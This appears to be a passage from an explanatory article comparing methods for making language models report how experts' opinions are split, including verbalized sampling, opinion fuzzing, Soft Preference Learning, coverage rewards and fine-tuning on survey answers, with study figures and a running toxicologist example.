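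This method improves the stated estimate, and the answer itself states the split for users who think to ask. None of these studies tested it on a panel of experts. If a field has never polled its members, "60/30/10" may be a guess even though it looks like a measurement, so it helps to also ask where the figures come from.

### Ask for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized sampling*, a technique from 2025, asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. A program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), post-training pushes a model towards the most typical answer because raters tend to prefer familiar text, but a request for several answers requires the model to give others too.

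For the chemical, the list might be "harmful" (0.6), "safe" (0.3) and "undecided" (0.1). Drawing one answer from the list each time restores the spread across repeated answers, but each user sees only one of them. Someone who wants to learn about the disagreement would need to see the whole list.

Asking a model for a distribution of answers can produce much more variety than asking repeatedly for one answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a single request for a distribution of travel destinations produced 34 or 35 destinations, while repeated requests for one destination produced almost no variety. But most of the gain may come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to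 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possible answers with the original prompt and 92.8% with the plain request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89.3% and 92.4%, respectively.

The meaning of the probabilities is also unclear. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the technique's developers compared them with how often each answer appears in a body of text, using lists such as countries and programming languages. If the minority of toxicologists writes most of the papers, a good match on that test would not show how opinion is split among them all. The user should therefore say whether "probability" means the share of toxicologists who hold a view or the chance that the view is true.

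For the second meaning, asking for probabilities that sum to 1 can help. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that this improved calibration on several sets of questions with known answers, especially for smaller models. But it made Qwen3-4B's calibration worse on a set of olympiad problems.

### Repeat the question in different ways

Another method, sometimes called *opinion fuzzing*, is to ask several models the same question in different wordings and from the points of view of different imagined people (*personas*). The user runs each combination a few times and then checks which changes affected the answers.

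Suppose five models answer four wordings of a question five times each, and 20 of the 100 answers are "safe". If all 20 come from one model, the models disagree. If all 20 come from one wording, such as "Is there proof that this chemical is harmful?", the models may have been answering a different question, because proof is a higher standard than likelihood. The split is 80 to 20 in both cases, so the user has to record which model and wording produced each answer.

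This method can show how much answers vary across repeated requests and across models. Averaging the results may also give a better single estimate, because some random errors cancel out. But there is little reason to expect the 80/20 split to match the experts' split, because assistants share many tendencies and personas can add stereotypes, as the simulated philosophers of biology did. The method also takes 100 requests, and one direct question about expert opinion may give a more accurate picture.

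### Reward variety during training

The method that Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning (the "Diverse Preference Learning" of their title), gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, α and β. It maximizes

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

The entropy is that of the model's own answers. The cross-entropy is high when the starting model would have given those answers a low probability. With two possible answers, let *s* be the starting probability of "harmful", *p* the share of raters who prefer it, and *q* its probability after training. The optimum is then

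*q*/(1 − *q*) = (*s*/(1 − *s*))^(β/α) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives the standard result. If the starting odds are even, only α matters. An answer that 60% of raters prefer then appears 98% of the time at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2, and 60% at α = 1, which matches the raters' share.

The researchers could not use α = 1 in practice, because the quality of answers fell as α rose. They got the best results from intermediate values. Their example stories use α = 0.2, and at that value, if 80% of raters prefer one answer, the model still almost never gives the other. The method is also meant to reproduce the raters' preferences, which may differ from the toxicologists' opinions.

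Soft Preference Learning has an advantage over raising the temperature when the model is used. Temperature acts on each token separately. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being nonsense, about 63% of 200-token answers will contain at least one. Soft Preference Learning acts on whole answers, so the best ones remain the most probable. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than ordinary temperature on all nine pairs of measures. It also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

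More variety made single answers less accurate. On easy school mathematics problems, the more varied model, with α only 10% above β, was right on 24.3% of single attempts, compared with 34.2% for the standard model. On hard problems with 128 attempts, the more varied model found a correct answer more often (58.3% against 48.8%). That helps when a program can check all 128 answers, but not when a user reads one answer to a contested question.

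### Reward coverage of viewpoints

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes training that puts more viewpoints into the wording of one answer. Its researchers started from a collection of everyday moral situations, each with at least five viewpoints. A language model had written most of these viewpoints and people had reviewed them. The researchers first taught models to list viewpoints and then summarize them, and then used reinforcement learning with three rewards:

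- up to 1.5 for the share of reference viewpoints that the list covers
- up to 0.3 for listing distinct viewpoints
- up to 0.2 for following the format.

A small program matches each listed viewpoint to at most one reference. If the references for the chemical are "harmful", "safe" and "undecided", an answer that lists all three can earn 2.0, while one that lists "safe" and two wordings of "harmful" earns 1.3. When the researchers removed the reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer as training pushed the model toward higher coverage.

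The reward does not depend on how many people hold each view, so this training does nothing to prevent false balance. Adding an invented fourth position would not lower the reward, as long as it differed from the others.

On the researchers' own test, a separate model estimated the probability that each answer stated the reference viewpoints. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2%. When prompted for multiple perspectives, the untrained version averaged 27.3% and GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2%. But the references came from the same collection as the training data. On the benchmark that Poole-Dayan and colleagues built from real people's views, with the judging question changed to suit answers with several perspectives, the trained model scored 0.428. The prompted, untrained version scored 0.337 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. A user of a strong assistant could therefore get about as much coverage by asking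 for multiple perspectives.

The training needs eight high-end processors for the largest model, and it can also teach models to follow a formula. The original collection sorts viewpoints into values, rights and duties. One trained model, writing about playing video games when there is no work to do, brought up a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society.

### Train on people's answers

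Developers can also fine-tune a model on many people's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, did this with four small assistants and three large opinion surveys. They measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. For the toxicologists, this score is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always answers "harmful" scores 1, about 2.2 times as high. Before fine-tuning, the median ratio of the model's score to the survey respondents' score was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four models. With enough survey answers, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

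They also prove that this error cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, the model's figure is within 0.1 of the human one. A small error doesn't imply a small divergence, because the figure, like entropy, doesn't depend on which answer gets which share.

Training on more survey data does not always make models report disagreement more faithfully. Ziaei's survey training and Shi and Haupt's preference training on philosophers' answers both reduced the spread of answers. The method also needs a lot of data. Economists have cast tens of thousands of votes in the Clark Center's polls, but most fields have nothing comparable.

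### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps a model predict how people will disagree. They compared ordinary assistants, which either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first (*chain-of-thought*), with DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. The models had between 8 and 671 billion parameters. The tests used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies.

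The table averages results over datasets and model sizes, for cases where the model stated the shares and the prompt had no labeled examples. Distance is the gap between the model's stated share of people who chose a label and the actual share. The correlation measures how well a model identified which texts divide people.

| Model | Distance, random texts | Correlation, random texts | Distance, divisive texts |
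|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct answer | 0.254 | 0.22 | 0.260 |
| Ordinary, reasoning first | 0.235 | 0.24 | 0.211 |
| DeepSeek-R1 type | 0.228 | 0.24 | 0.246 |

Written reasoning helped ordinary assistants, especially on divisive texts. The researchers conclude that training on checkable problems, as in the R1 models, does significant harm on those texts. The averages only partly support this, since the R1 models did worse than ordinary assistants that reasoned first but slightly better than those that answered directly. When the prompt included five labeled examples, the R1 models did worse than both (0.264, against 0.238 with reasoning and 0.243 without; lower is better). Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely helped.

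In 85% of a sample of texts where the largest R1 model and its ordinary counterpart disagreed, the R1 model's reasoning focused on the labeling instructions, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account. This may explain the difference between them. The smaller R1 models were trained to imitate the largest one's output, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training on problems with checkable answers.

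None of the three approaches did well. The minority's share on every divisive text was between a third and a half, so a model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.167, which is smaller than any average error in the table. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers picked these texts for their disagreement and the models weren't given that information. But the correlations on random texts are also weak. Much smaller models that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels did better on most of the datasets.

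The results suggest asking an ordinary assistant to explain why experts might disagree before it estimates what share of them hold each view. This may not apply to toxicologists, whose disagreements depend more on evidence than on how a reader reacts to an insult.

### Noise and stereotypes

A method can make answers more varied without making them more faithful. Slocum and colleagues had models respond to 60 political statements 32 times each, and used another model to score how strongly each response agreed. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased the spread of these scores about as much as their own method did. But in a published example, the response at temperature 1.4 breaks down into gibberish, with fragments of code and several languages, and the scoring model still rated it "strongly agree".

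The table shows where each method can add spread and what the studies compared it with.

| Method | Where the spread appears | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the split | Stated estimate | People's answers (*CogGym*, *BehaviorBench*, Ni and colleagues) |
| Several answers with probabilities | Repeated answers or wording | Variety or coverage of possible answers (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, *No Single Best Model for Diversity*) |
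| Soft Preference Learning | Repeated answers | Variety, quality and accuracy, but not people's opinions (Slocum and colleagues) |
| Coverage rewards | Wording | Mostly machine-written viewpoints, plus a test on real people's views with a model as judge (*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*) |
| Training on survey answers | Repeated answers | The amount of variety in people's answers (Skobelev and colleagues) |

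Asking a model to state how opinion is split is the method with the best evidence, because researchers compared the shares it gave with the shares of people who held each view. That comparison can still miss stereotypes unless researchers also make it for each group separately. Checking each group matters most when a user asks who disagrees and why.
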